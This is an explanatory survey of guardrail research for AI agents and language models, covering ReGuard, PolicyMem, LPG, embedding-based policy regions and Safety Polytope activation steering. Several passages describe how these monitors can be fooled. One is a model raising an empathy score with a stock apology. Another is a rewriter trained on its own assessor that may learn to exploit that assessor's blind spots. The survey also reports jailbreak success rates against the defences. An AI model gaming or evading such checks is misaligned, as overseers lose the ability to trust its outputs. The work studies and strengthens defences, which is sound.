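Pandya and colleagues use their guardrail, ReGuard, to try to learn what they can't write down. ReGuard works with the latent state, z, a vector that summarises what the agent has recently observed and done. The policy defines failure as something that happens in the outside world, such as a collision. A margin ℓ(s) measures how far the true situation s is from failure, which in the driving test is the distance to the nearest obstacle or road edge.

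The safety value of a latent state is the best worst-case margin that any way of acting could achieve from there:

V(z) = max over action policies of (min over time of ℓ(s)).

If the best possible steering keeps the car at least 2 metres from everything, V is 2. If even the best steering ends in a crash, V is negative. States with V ≥ 0 form the latent safe set, and the rest form the latent unsafe set, where failure is unavoidable even if it has not happened yet.

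A related function, Q(z, a), gives the same value on the assumption that the agent takes action a first. The guardrail uses it both to judge and to correct:

- If Q(z, a) > 0, the agent's action a goes ahead.
- Otherwise, the guardrail substitutes the action with the highest Q.

The guardrail replaces the agent's action with the safest one, which may not be the nearest. The new action leads to a new situation, which produces a new z. The guardrail does not itself move z to the closest point of the safe set.

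Nobody can calculate Q exactly for a language model, so Pandya and colleagues trained a small one, Llama-3.2-1B, by trial and error in simulators to estimate it. The training target accounts for the smallest margin along the way, so a long safe stretch can't make up for one collision.

**Driving.** The agent received a text description of a simulated car's position and nearby obstacles, and chose among three steering commands. These are the results for several guardrails:

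| Guardrail | Reached the goal safely | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Trained like ReGuard, but with access to the true positions | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| Trained to copy that guardrail's actions | 81.9% | 16.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Trained on a language model's safety judgements | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, no special training | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o, no special training | 31.7% | 68.2% |

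ReGuard performed fairly close to the version with perfect information, while guardrails that used a language model to judge safety did much worse. ReGuard's main weakness was overconfidence. It had flagged as unsafe only 56% of the actions from which it then tried and failed to recover.

Pandya and colleagues then put ReGuard around three Llama agents of different sizes, without retraining it for each. It achieved the highest success rate with all three. They compared it with a version of Meta's LlamaGuard classifier that they had trained for driving. The classifier had the lowest failure rate, but only because the simulation stopped whenever the classifier detected danger, which a real car can't do. It got no more cars to the goal than the agents did alone.

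Adding a recovery policy to LlamaGuard didn't help much, even though one of the policies tested did nearly as well as a policy with perfect information when it did all the driving. LlamaGuard had learned to recognise only actions that would cause a crash on the next step, and by then it was often too late to recover. A good recovery policy therefore needs an assessor that flags danger while recovery is still possible.

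In the second test, the agent had to get a shopping cart under a $50 budget but could remove only five items before checkout. In one run, the cart started at $469.89. An unguarded agent removed five items and reached checkout with a total of $118.98, while ReGuard removed five that brought the total down to $40.94. A rule that checked each removal separately would have allowed all of the unguarded agent's choices, because each one lowered the total.

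ReGuard succeeded with seven of the eight starting carts, as did GPT-4o without special training. The three Llama models each succeeded with four or five. Eight carts are too few to draw many further conclusions from.

**Advising a driver.** In the third test, the guardrail could only give written advice to a driver, played by another language model. With ReGuard's advice, the driver's success rate rose from 44.9% to 64.2%, or from 26.4% to 41.6% for a driver that listened only to urgent warnings. ReGuard intervened in well over half of the steps. Pandya and colleagues gave it the correct steering command each time, so the test measured only whether it could persuade the driver.

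The method needs a simulator that reliably detects when something has gone wrong. Like safe-completion training, it fixes the policy in advance, so a new refund limit would require retraining.

### Rules without a number

Many rules have no natural scale. Suppose the shop refunds only faults that the customer didn't cause. If she dropped the appliance, the nearest allowed refund is 0, so the correction blocks the refund. A guardrail that checks only the limit of 500 would pay her 500 instead. Finding out who broke the appliance is the hard part, and geometry can't help with it.

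*Human-AI Safety* describes a hypothetical safety filter for conversation. When an assistant is about to suggest heating food in a bowl, the filter adds that the bowl must be microwave-safe. The change is small and useful, but nobody has defined a distance measure that would show whether it is the smallest change that works.

A designer can make a vague rule measurable by scoring the qualities it mentions. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, 2026) does this for chatbots and robots that make small talk, support autism therapy at home or help calm pupils at school. In one example, the system must show empathy when a user is frustrated. A program estimates the user's frustration and the empathy of the proposed reply, both from 0 to 1. If frustration is high, the reply must score at least 0.50 for empathy, so a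 reply that scores 0.21 falls short by 0.29.

The designer also sets a tolerance for each rule. A reply that scores 0.47 passes with a tolerance of 0.05, perhaps with advice to the model to do better next time, but fails with a tolerance of 0.01. The designer might choose the looser tolerance for a rule about tone and the stricter one for a rule about harmful content.

The score measures how far a reply falls short, but a shortfall of 0.29 doesn't determine which words to change. Countless sentences score 0.50, and most have nothing to do with the conversation. Ramnauth and colleagues therefore return the draft to the model for correction with an explanation of the broken rule, or use a prepared fallback, rather than calculate a nearest reply.

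The score can also be wrong, or a model can raise it just by adding "I'm so sorry to hear that" to a dismissive answer. Ramnauth and colleagues don't claim an absolute guarantee, because their system relies on uncertain estimates of social behaviour. They also allow for two problems that don't arise with a refund limit. Rules can conflict, and a reply can pass when the guardrail's confidence in its verdict is too low.

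### Checking the correction separately

Even a purely numerical correction can go wrong when the result is rounded. Suppose refunds to three customers may not exceed 500 in total, and the agent proposes 300 for each. The nearest allowed point by straight-line distance is 166.666… for each customer. A program that rounds to the nearest cent would pay 166.67 three times, for a total of 500.01, which is over the limit.

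One proposal is to treat the program that finds corrections as untrusted. A separate checker tests every corrected action against all the limits, and the action runs only if it passes. If the checker finds a violation or hits an error, the agent has to try again. The corrector can then be complicated, badly written or under an attacker's control without letting a forbidden action through. LEANGUARD similarly uses a search to suggest repairs and a small proof checker to verify them. This division makes sense because checking three payments against a limit only requires adding them up, while finding the best three payments requires an optimisation.

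The checker tests only whether the correction obeys the limits. A faulty corrector could change every excessive refund to 0 and pass each time. If the safe set is convex and the designer uses straight-line distance, the checker can test for this as well. The correction a′ is the nearest allowed point to the proposal a if and only if a′ is in C and

(a − a′) · (x − a′) ≤ 0 for every x in C,

which means that no allowed point lies further than a′ in the direction of the original proposal. For a refund of 900, a correction to 0 fails this test because 500 lies further in that direction.

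The checker also has to use current data. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, point out that a robot's target can be out of date before the robot acts, because its surroundings change while it computes. Payments have the same problem. If two agents share a daily budget with 500 left, a checker could approve a corrected refund of 500 for each before either payment is recorded, and the shop would pay out 1,000. To prevent this, the system has to reserve the money in the same step as the check.

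## Representing written policies as regions of an embedding space

A written rule, such as one against dangerous advice, doesn't come with a numerical score that a guardrail can reduce. But an embedding model can turn any text into a list of numbers, so researchers have tried to represent written policies as regions of an embedding space, where a guardrail could judge an answer by its position.

### Similarity to example texts

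The simplest version stores examples instead of the policy. An operator collects texts that break the rules and computes an embedding for each. When a new payload arrives, the guardrail looks for stored examples close to it. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity. For two vectors u and v of length 1, it is

u · v = u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + uₙvₙ,

which is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. If the guardrail flags everything with a similarity of at least 0.9 to some example, the forbidden region is a collection of small caps on a sphere, one around each example. Adding an example adds a cap, and nobody has to retrain a model.

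*PolicyMem* (Bei, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares its system with two others that look up similar texts. RAR plants forbidden documents in a search index and rejects queries that retrieve them. Class-RAG retrieves labelled examples with explanations and gives them to a trained classifier, so similarity determines only which examples the classifier reads.

They scored each system by F1, which combines the share of flagged answers that really are unsafe with the share of unsafe answers that the system flags. A perfect score is 1. Averaged over five benchmarks, RAR scored 0.66 and Class-RAG 0.67 on unsafe answers. A general 3-billion-parameter model given only a prompt scored 0.64, so looking up similar texts added little. But these were competitors' methods, and they might have scored higher with other settings.

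One weakness of similarity is that it depends heavily on topic. A stored recipe for chlorine gas will be close to the paragraph that recommends mixing bleach with vinegar, but probably also to a warning never to mix them.

### How PolicyMem represents a rule

PolicyMem starts from the text of each rule. Its assessor works in four steps:

1. A small language model reads the rule and produces one vector for it.
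2. A trained component, the compiler, turns this vector into eight directions in a space of 256 dimensions. A standard calculation makes the directions perpendicular and gives each a length of 1. They form the columns of a matrix U.
3. The same language model reads the user's query together with the answer. A second trained component turns the result into a vector z in the same space, also of length 1.
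4. For each policy, the assessor calculates the projection energy, e = ‖Uᵀz‖².

The eight directions span a subspace, which is a flat region through the origin, like a plane in ordinary space. The entries of Uᵀz measure how far z extends along each direction, and the energy is the sum of their squares. The energy equals 1 if z lies within the subspace and 0 if z is perpendicular to it.

High energy signals a violation. The subspace marks where forbidden answers lie, unlike a safe set or the "constraint manifold" in the Auton framework, which contains the allowed actions. PolicyMem uses projection only to measure how much of z lies in the subspace. Moving z onto the subspace would make the answer look as much like a violation as possible.

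The assessor then reduces the energies to seven numbers: the highest energy, the mean, the second highest, the gap between the top two, a measure of how evenly the energy is spread over the policies, 1 minus the highest energy, and the square root of the highest energy. The language model receives these numbers in a second pass and outputs "safe" or "unsafe". Its input in this pass includes neither the answer nor the names of the policies, so all its information about the answer comes from the energies.

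Three of the seven numbers can be calculated from the others, so only four are independent. None of the seven depends on which policy has which energy. An energy of 0.74 therefore has the same effect whether the policy concerns weapons or rudeness, and an operator can't set a stricter threshold for one than for the other at this stage.

If the verdict is "unsafe", PolicyMem looks up the written descriptions of the policies with the highest energies and gives them to a second language model, along with the query and the answer. This rewriter receives only this text, not z, U or the energies. It produces a new answer, which goes through the loop of assessment and revision described earlier.

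PolicyMem can also locate the offending passage by hiding one span at a time and measuring how far a policy's energy falls. Bei and colleagues use this to explain verdicts but don't pass the locations to the rewriter.

### An example in five dimensions

Suppose the space has five dimensions and the shop has two policies. Policy A forbids advice that could poison someone and spans axes 1 and 2. Policy B forbids revealing personal data and spans axes 3 and 4. The encoder reads the mould answer, including the paragraph about bleach and vinegar, and produces

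z = (0.7, 0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.4).

The energies are

- e_A = 0.7² + 0.5² = 0.74
- e_B = 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.10

The assessor flags the answer and passes the text of policy A to the rewriter, which replaces the dangerous paragraph with a warning. The encoder reads the new answer and produces (0.1, 0.3, 0.3, 0.1, 0.894). Both energies are now about 0.10, and the assessor accepts the answer. These are the numbers behind the two verdicts:

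| Summary of the energies | Before the rewrite | After the rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Highest | 0.74 | 0.10 |
| Mean | 0.42 | 0.10 |
| Second highest | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Gap between the top two | 0.64 | 0 |
| Evenness, from 0 to 1 | 0.53 | 1 |
| 1 minus the highest | 0.26 | 0.90 |
| Square root of the highest | 0.86 | 0.32 |

A guardrail could instead try to correct the vector directly. Removing everything along axes 1 and 2 leaves (0, 0, 0.3, 0.1, 0.4), which becomes about (0, 0, 0.59, 0.20, 0.78) after rescaling to length 1. The energy for policy A is now 0, but the energy for policy B has risen from 0.10 to 0.38, even though no personal data has been added. The answer the user sees also stays the same, because changing an embedding doesn't change the text. PolicyMem avoids both problems by changing the text and then computing a new vector from it.

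### What the assessor learns from

The written rule only gives a subspace its starting position. After that, the position depends on labelled answers, with between 13,000 and 136,000 training examples in each of the five collections that Bei and colleagues used. Training minimises a weighted sum of four terms:

L = L_verdict + 0.5 L_align + 0.05 L_overlap + 0.3 L_policy

L_verdict penalises wrong verdicts. L_align pulls each unsafe answer towards the subspaces of the policies that annotators say it breaks, and pushes safe answers away from all of them. L_policy trains each energy to predict whether the answer breaks the corresponding policy.

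L_overlap penalises subspaces that share directions. Some sharing is unavoidable, because the five collections together have 77 policies, and their 77 × 8 = 616 directions can't all be perpendicular in 256 dimensions. One answer can therefore raise the energy of several policies. But in a sample of 400 unsafe answers, the policies that annotators had marked had a mean energy of 0.618, compared with 0.098 for the rest.

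The vector that the language model computes for a rule changes as the model trains. To keep the subspaces stable, the system updates each rule's vector only every 100 steps and keeps 90% of the old value.

To test whether the subspaces help, Bei and colleagues replaced them with a small neural network that worked directly on the rules' vectors. The F1 score for unsafe answers fell from 0.88 to 0.78, so the subspaces do help, at least compared with this alternative.

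A trained subspace, though, reflects how annotators applied a rule, which may differ from what the rule says. If they applied it more strictly than its wording requires, the subspace would encode that stricter version. An operator can read LEANGUARD's formal rules and spot a refund limit mistyped as 5,000, but can't check a subspace the same way, because it consists of eight directions in 256 dimensions.

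### Detecting violations and naming the rule

Bei and colleagues tested "specialist" assessors, each of which learns one benchmark's policies from that benchmark's training examples, and a "co-trained" assessor that handles all 77 policies at once. The table gives F1 scores for unsafe answers with the 3-billion-parameter model.

| Benchmark | Specialist | Co-trained | Best other system |
|---|---|---|---|
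| BeaverTails | 0.877 | 0.867 | 0.865 (GuardReasoner) |
| WildGuardMix | 0.744 | 0.757 | 0.792 (MD-Judge) |
| Aegis 2.0 | 0.885 | 0.878 | 0.878 (NeMoGuard) |
| BingoGuard | 0.974 | 0.960 | 0.966 (WildGuard) |
| SafeRLHF | 0.957 | 0.938 | 0.938 (Nemotron) |
| Average | 0.887 | 0.880 | 0.863 (WildGuard) |

The specialists lead on four benchmarks, by less than two percentage points each. On WildGuardMix, which includes prompts written to trick a model, five other guardrails beat the specialist and three beat the co-trained version. PolicyMem had an advantage because it had trained on examples from each benchmark, while its competitors ran as released. Some competitors had a similar advantage on one benchmark, since WildGuard's developers also created WildGuardMix.

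PolicyMem takes 28 milliseconds per answer, about a third as long as Llama Guard 3, because it generates no explanation. Its 77 subspaces take up 0.6 megabytes, but the operator also has to run the language model that computes z.

PolicyMem's clearest advantage is in identifying which rule an answer breaks. It averaged 0.863 on mean average precision, which is 1 if the violated policies always rank above all the others. The best of three general models with only a prompt averaged 0.587, but the comparison favors PolicyMem because those models had no training for the task. The ranking still matters, because a description of the wrong rule could lead the rewriter to fix the wrong paragraph.

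Scoring each policy separately also makes the result independent of the order of the policies. When Bei and colleagues gave a language model of the same size all the policies in one prompt and then shuffled them, its top-ranked policy changed for 28.3% of unsafe answers. PolicyMem's top-ranked policy never changed, because each energy depends only on z and one subspace.

### The assessor that trains the rewriter

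Once the assessor is ready, it supplies all the training signals for the rewriter. The rewriter produces several versions of each unsafe answer, and the assessor scores them. In the first stage, the rewriter learns to imitate the highest-scoring version. In the second, it produces new versions and learns to prefer those the assessor confidently accepts over those the assessor rejects. This training requires no human editors or larger teacher model.

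Two language models, o3 and GPT-5.2, then scored the rewrites from 1 to 4 on safety, how much legitimate content survived, and how well they served any legitimate part of the request. A rewrite passed if it scored at least 3 on every criterion that applied. Each rewriter had one attempt per answer, and the figures are averages over the five benchmarks.

| Rewriter | Safety | Content kept | Helpfulness | Passed |
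|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B with a prompt | 2.59 | 3.65 | 2.26 | 37.8% |
| Qwen3-8B with a prompt | 3.49 | 3.56 | 2.88 | 69.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B with GPT-4o as teacher | 3.80 | 3.48 | 2.83 | 69.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B with PolicyMem as teacher | 3.98 | 3.50 | 2.84 | 76.8% |

The last two rows show the same starting model trained with different teachers. PolicyMem's assessor improved safety, the only one of the three qualities it scores, but made almost no difference to the other two. The mean safety rating was 3.98 out of 4, so at most about 1% of the ratings can have been below 3. Nearly all of the 23% of rewrites that failed must therefore have lost legitimate content or been unhelpful.

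The rewriter trained only on examples from BeaverTails and WildGuardMix, so its results on the other three benchmarks are better evidence that it can handle unfamiliar policies.

In a separate test of the full loop, the assessor accepted 99.1% of flagged answers after one rewrite and at least 99.9% within three. These rates are little evidence of safety, because the rewriter was trained to satisfy this same assessor. If the assessor can't recognise a dangerous dilution of bleach when it is given as a ratio, it won't flag such an answer, and during training it may reward rewrites that express the danger as a ratio. A second assessor with different training could catch some of these errors. The ratings from o3 and GPT-5.2 are more independent, and they suggest that the rewriter didn't exploit such gaps on a large scale, although no people checked the ratings.

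### Adding a rule

An operator can add a policy by writing a description, which the existing compiler turns into a subspace without changing the others. The energies of the old policies stay the same, but the verdict on an answer can still change because the mean and the evenness now include the new policy.

Bei and colleagues tried this with the 20 policies of Aegis 2.0. With no labelled examples, detection reached 92% of the score of a version trained on everything from the start. Attribution was poor, with a mean average precision of 0.271. With 50 examples per policy, or up to 1,000 in all, attribution rose to 93% of the fully trained version's score.

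The new descriptions may have contributed little to the detection figure. In another experiment, the researchers trained the assessor on four collections and tested it on the fifth without adding the fifth's policies. They measured how often a randomly chosen unsafe answer had a higher top energy than a randomly chosen safe one. The average was 93.0%, compared with 95.8% when the assessor had all the policies. The collections cover many of the same harms, so the old subspaces detect most of the new violations.

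A shop's rule that agents may not promise delivery dates resembles none of these harms, so the low initial score for attribution is probably a better guide to how PolicyMem would handle the rule from a description alone.

Learning from the 50 examples also adjusts the encoder and the compiler, which moves the existing subspaces. Training mixes in old examples to limit the damage. When the researchers added the five collections one after another, F1 scores on the first four fell by an average of 1.6% from where they were just after each collection was added. An operator who adds a rule this way would have to retest the old rules.

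### Guardrails that read the rules as text

An assessor that flags violations of rules it has never received is useful against familiar harms but a problem for an operator who has removed a rule on purpose. In *LPG*, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) tested for this with guardrails that read the policy as ordinary text. They took unsafe cases and deleted only the rule that each one broke, which made "safe" the correct verdict. The general model Qwen3-4B changed its verdict in 64% of cases, or 82% when it could reason in writing first. DynaGuard-8B, a specialised guardrail, did so in only 36%. It had apparently learned what usually counts as harmful and often ignored the rules it was given. Shuffling the rules also cut its accuracy from 81.7% to 74.2%.

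Their own system, Latent Policy Guardrail (LPG), is called "latent" because of how it reasons, and it contains no policy region. A reasoning model normally writes out its reasoning word by word. LPG instead feeds its hidden state back in as the next input ten times, with four steps for the user's intent and six for the relevant rules. It then writes a short verdict with the numbers of the violated rules. LPG does not rewrite outputs itself, but an operator could use those numbers to choose instructions for a rewriter, as PolicyMem does.

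LPG took 0.75 seconds per case on average, compared with 8.4 seconds for Qwen3-4B when it reasoned in writing. On GuardSet-X, whose training examples LPG had learned from, LPG's accuracy was 96.9% and DynaGuard-8B's was 81.7%. On a harder benchmark with shuffled lists and deleted rules, LPG scored 72.2% and DynaGuard-8B scored 71.8%. If a model reads the current rules as text, an operator can change them without retraining it, but the model's verdicts won't necessarily follow them.

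### The "latent policy manifold"

The phrase "latent policy manifold" appears in a proposal for choosing instructions. Kim and Addisie (2026), in *Latent Policy Manifold for Governing and Selecting Orthogonal AI Directives*, address the problem of a company that has accumulated many instructions for its language models, some of them redundant or in conflict. Their system turns each instruction into a vector and stacks the vectors into a matrix M. It then applies a matrix factorisation such as singular value decomposition,

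M = AΣBᵀ,

where the columns of B are perpendicular directions, and Σ records how much of the variation among the instructions lies along each. These directions define the "manifold", which is again a flat subspace.

One component uses the embedding space to find redundant instructions in the collection. Another selects relevant instructions for each query whose embeddings are perpendicular to one another. For a complaint about a faulty appliance, the system might select the refund limit and only one of two instructions to be polite, because the embeddings of the two politeness instructions point in nearly the same direction.

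This geometry affects the answer by determining what text the model receives before it writes. It is not used to judge or rewrite the finished answer. Kim and Addisie suggest that shorter, less repetitive instructions may make a model more efficient and predictable.

During selection, the system may treat "refund faulty goods without asking a manager" and "never refund faulty goods without asking a manager" as duplicates and keep the wrong one if their vectors are close together.

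### Regions on a sphere

Phadke (2025), in *Semantic Geometry for Policy-Constrained Interpretation*, uses a region to represent the evidence and keeps the policy separate. In the main example, a system decides on mortgage applications. Each fact, such as the applicant's income, becomes a vector wᵢ of length 1, which is a point on a sphere. The region of supported interpretations contains every point of the form

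(α₁w₁ + … + αₙwₙ) / ‖α₁w₁ + … + αₙwₙ‖, with every αᵢ ≥ 0 and at least one above 0.

Three facts form the corners of a triangle on the sphere. The policy is a function ρ that gives each point a score from 0 to 1. The system chooses the highest-scoring point in the region and refuses if that score is below a threshold. It also refuses if the facts don't fit within one half of the sphere, which Phadke interprets as a contradiction.

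A language model would then write a text for the chosen point, and the system would encode the text to check that it is close enough to that point. In theory, this design goes further than PolicyMem, because the system uses geometry to choose the content before any text exists. But the experiment only involved approving or rejecting loans, so it didn't test whether a language model can write a text to match a given point.

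The policies in the experiment are also simpler than the geometry used to represent them. The strict one requires a loan of at most 80% of the property's value and a credit score of at least 700. A program could check both numbers in the application, but Phadke assumes functions that can extract them from a point on the sphere.

The mathematics also has a gap. One theorem states that adding facts can only shrink the region, but under the definition above, adding a fact can only enlarge it or leave it unchanged, just as a third point can turn a line segment into a triangle. The proof defines the region differently, as the overlap of circles on the sphere, one for each fact. The theorem holds for that region, but not for the one the system is supposed to use.

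Phadke reports that in a test on 100,000 mortgages, the system approved no loans that later turned out to be defective. But the reported approvals and rejections add up to only 200 for each policy. Finding no errors among the 159 loans approved under the standard policy would be consistent with a true error rate of up to about 1.9%, slightly above the 1.8% rate of one of the ordinary classifiers in the comparison.

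### Negation, numbers and exceptions

All of these methods need the encoder to separate texts that a policy treats differently. That difference often depends on one word, and embeddings can be insensitive to one-word changes. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) gives the example of "I go to school" and "I do not go to school", which get similar vectors although they contradict each other. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) finds that most general-purpose embedding models fail a simple negation test, in which one of two sentences should be much closer in meaning to a third.

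Length makes the problem worse, because one word is a smaller part of the whole. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) compares two long sentences, one stating that funding "may be available" and the other that it "may very well be available". Their cosine similarity is 0.96, and it rises to 0.98 when one of them is negated. This is only one pair, but it shows that a contradiction can score as more similar than a paraphrase. In a six-paragraph answer about mould, the word "never" before "mix bleach with vinegar" would be an even smaller change.

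In Phadke's system, this means contradictory facts could easily fit within one half of the sphere, so the system wouldn't refuse. It also makes Kim and Addisie's system more likely to mix up the two refund instructions.

The vector may still contain the information, however. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) studies models that embed images and text in the same space. Adding "not" to a concept moved its vector by 31% of its length, in a fairly consistent direction across concepts. The paper concludes that the encoder does register negation and that the problem is using similarity to detect it. The result covers only short phrases about images, but it suggests that a component trained to read the vector, such as PolicyMem's, could pick up differences that cosine similarity misses. Developers can also train the encoder itself. Of the two papers on negation in text embeddings, one proposes further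 training on contrasting sentences and the other proposes adding a small adapter.

Numbers pose a similar problem. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 widely used embedding models on artificial financial texts and found that they generally struggled to capture numerical details, such as whether a company's market share grew by 2% or by 20%. Refunds of 500 and 5,000 also differ by a single digit, and the shop allows only one. Software can check the refund by comparing two numbers, without an embedding. The finding is more worrying for text, where a safe dose and a lethal one may also differ by a single digit.

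The energy formula makes exceptions hard to represent. Suppose policy A in the five-dimensional example exempts passages quoted from an approved safety leaflet, and axis 5 indicates whether a passage comes from one. Any text with 0.7 and 0.5 on the first two axes has an energy of 0.74 for policy A, whatever its position on axis 5. The operator can't fix this by adding the exception as another policy, because the verdict doesn't depend on which policy has which energy, so a high energy for the exception would count the same as a second violation.

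Opposite directions can't represent opposite meanings in this formula either, because squaring removes the sign and gives the vectors z and −z the same energy. PolicyMem can distinguish a warning from an instruction only if the encoder places the warning outside the subspace.

An encoder can learn such distinctions from labelled examples. PolicyMem's encoder reads the query and answer together and trains on thousands of them, so its good benchmark results don't conflict with the evidence about general-purpose embeddings. Much of that performance therefore comes from the encoder, though a reader might attribute it to the subspace. A rule with an unusual exception would need examples of that exception, and an operator who has just written the rule won't have any. A useful test would be to take answers that PolicyMem judges correctly, add or remove a "not", change one number or add an exempting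 phrase, and check whether the verdict changes when it should.

### Does language lie on a manifold?

Researchers often assume the manifold hypothesis, which is the idea that data such as text lie on or near a smooth surface that is a manifold in the strict mathematical sense. In *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*, Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025) tested this hypothesis on the vectors that four open language models assign to tokens.

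Their test counts the tokens within a distance r of a given token. On a smooth surface with d dimensions, the count grows roughly as rᵈ, as long as r is small compared with the surface's radius of curvature. Doubling r should give about four times as many neighbours on a two-dimensional surface and eight times as many on a three-dimensional one. Plotting the logarithm of the count against the logarithm of r should therefore give a straight line with slope d. A sudden change of slope is evidence against a smooth surface at that token.

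| Model | Tokens tested | Tokens that failed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT2 | 50,257 | 68 |
| Llemma7B | 32,016 | 33 |
| Mistral7B | 32,016 | 40 |
| Pythia6.9B | 50,254 | 54 |

Only about one token in a thousand failed the test, but a surface with even one such point is not a manifold. Many of the tokens that failed were word fragments or tokens that can only begin a word. The test can only reject smoothness, so passing it is not evidence that the surface is smooth. The estimated number of dimensions also varied widely within each model. In Mistral7B, a quarter of tokens had neighbourhoods with 9 dimensions or fewer, and another quarter had 220 or more. Robinson and colleagues acknowledge that a smooth surface could still fit the data if it curved very sharply, but distances along it would be unstable.

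These results apply to the token vectors that a model looks up before it processes any context. PolicyMem uses one vector for a whole query and answer, which it computes after the text has passed through the language model and a further trained component. Robinson and colleagues distinguish token vectors from embeddings of whole sequences, but they also prove that, under certain conditions, irregularities among the tokens carry through to the output of a typical model. Mistral7B and Pythia6.9B met these conditions on both of the study's estimates of dimension, while GPT2 and Llemma7B met them on only one. Later representations may therefore inherit some irregularities, but the study didn't measure any space like PolicyMem's.

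PolicyMem also doesn't need the manifold hypothesis. A flat subspace and the sphere of vectors with length 1 are both manifolds by definition, whatever texts lie on them. The energy formula gives a value for every point on that sphere. The method needs violations to have high energy and permitted answers to have low energy, which researchers can test with labelled answers even if the answers' embeddings are scattered irregularly.

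Smoothness would matter more to a guardrail that moved a text's vector into an allowed region and then looked for words to match. The guardrail would need some text to exist near the new point, and that text would need to mean nearly the same as the original, apart from the violation. Even an accurate measurement of energy can't establish that either condition holds.

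## Steering the model's internal state back into a safe region

With hidden states, unlike embeddings, a guardrail doesn't have to search for matching words, because the language model itself produces the text from them. A guardrail can therefore correct an answer before the text exists, by changing hidden states while the model writes. Researchers call this activation steering. In the systems that steer towards a learned region, the guardrail repeats four steps for each token:

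1. It runs the model up to a chosen layer and reads the hidden state h.
2. It tests whether h lies in a region learned from safe and unsafe examples.
3. If not, it replaces h with a state h′ inside the region, or at least closer to it.
4. It lets the model finish the computation from h′ and choose the next token.

This method uses the geometry both to assess the output and to change it. But steering can't change words the model has already written. If the mould answer has reached "mix the bleach with" before the state leaves the safe region, steering can change only the rest of the sentence.

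### Access to the model

An operator needs the model's weights and control of the software that runs it to interrupt the computation between two layers. An operator using an API can only send and receive text, perhaps with some token probabilities, and can't read or change hidden states, so only the supplier could add this kind of guardrail. Running a second, open model alongside wouldn't help, because changing its hidden states changes only its own text. The safe region is also specific to one layer of one model, so a new model needs a newly trained region.

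*The Safety Operator* (2026) optimises the representation of the prompt in advance, without a classifier or any intervention at run time, so it does not check individual answers.

### How Safety Polytope learns its region

Chen, As and Krause (2025), in *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, introduced Safety Polytope, or SaP. A polytope is a region with flat sides, called facets. Each facet has a direction a and a threshold b, and a state h passes its test if

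a · h ≤ b.

A state is allowed only if it passes the test for every facet.

For their experiments on attacks, Chen and colleagues saved the hidden state at layer 20 for every token of a model's outputs. They labelled every token of an unsafe output "unsafe", so the five sound paragraphs of the mould answer would count as unsafe examples along with the one about bleach. This labelling may help the guardrail react before the harmful words appear, but it may also cause the guardrail to steer the model even when its advice is sound.

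Training places the facets by penalising two kinds of error. With [x]₊ meaning x if x is positive and 0 otherwise, and κ as a safety margin:

- A safe example adds [κ + a · h − b]₊ for every facet.
- An unsafe example adds [κ − a · h + b]₊ for one facet assigned to it.

For a facet with b = 1 and κ = 0.2, a safe state with a · h = 0.9 adds a penalty of 0.1 because it is too close to the boundary. An unsafe state at 1.4 adds no penalty because it lies far enough outside. The assignment procedure spreads the unsafe examples over several facets instead of assigning them all to one.

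SaP's full version tests 16,384 features, f(h), instead of h itself. A small trained layer, the concept encoder, computes these features from h, and training pushes most of them towards zero. The encoder is meant to separate concepts that overlap in the hidden state. Seven kinds of attack on Ministral-8B succeeded 1.7% of the time on average when SaP used the encoder, compared with 51.5% when it didn't, which was slightly more often than with no defence.

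### Calculating the new state

When a state fails the test, SaP looks for the h′ that minimises

‖h − h′‖₁, subject to a · f(h′) ≤ b for every facet,

where ‖h − h′‖₁ is the sum of the absolute changes to the coordinates.

Suppose the hidden state has two dimensions, there is no encoder, and the only facet is h₁ ≤ 1. The state (1.4, 0.5) violates it by 0.4, so it moves to the nearest allowed state, (1, 0.5). The state (0.7, 0.5) satisfies it and stays where it is. If the facet is instead 0.8h₁ + 0.6h₂ ≤ 1, minimizing straight-line distance moves (1.4, 0.5) to about (1.06, 0.25), while minimizing SaP's measure moves it to (0.875, 0.5), changing only the first coordinate.

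No calculation this simple works with the encoder and dozens of facets, so SaP instead takes 100 small steps that reduce a weighted sum of the distance moved and the remaining violations. This sum doesn't force the result inside the region, so the corrected state can still be outside it. The correction can also move the state past the nearest allowed point, because the printed formula has another term that rewards states deeper inside the region. That term had zero weight for Ministral, but for Qwen2-1.5B its weight was 500 times the weight on violations.

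### Why the nearest state may not have the nearest meaning

Even an exact projection onto the region may not correct the text. Suppose that after "mix the bleach with", the later layers produce "vinegar" if h₁ is above 0.9 and "water" otherwise. Moving (1.4, 0.5) to (1, 0.5) satisfies the facet's constraint, h₁ ≤ 1, but the answer still recommends vinegar because h₁ is still above 0.9.

One remedy is to move the state some distance past the boundary. *ARGUS* (2025), a defence against injected instructions for models that also process images, calculates the minimum steering strength needed to reach a set margin. In the example, a margin of 0.2 would put h₁ at 0.8 and produce "water". In a real model, nobody knows in advance how large the margin has to be.

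A short move can also change the answer too much, because the distance formula weights all coordinates equally and the later layers don't. If h₁ also helps determine which language the answer is in, lowering it might switch the answer to French. Each new token becomes part of the input for the next, so one different word can change the rest of the answer.

The safe region may also contain states that the model never reaches in normal use, and its training doesn't ensure that it will produce sensible text from them. This could explain why, as Chen and colleagues report, SaP can make outputs incoherent under many attacks, particularly with Ministral.

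### SaP against attacks

Chen and colleagues tested SaP on three models with nine attack methods, eight from the HarmBench benchmark and one "adaptive" attack. For each model, they trained the polytope on 80% of the attack strings from the three most effective HarmBench methods. They also tried using the same polytope only to block responses, by making the model write "Sorry" as soon as a token failed the test. The table gives the average share of attacks that succeeded, followed by the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

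| Model | No defence | SaP steers | SaP only blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 12.9% / 45.8% | 0.3% / 45.7% | 0.02% / 44.6% |
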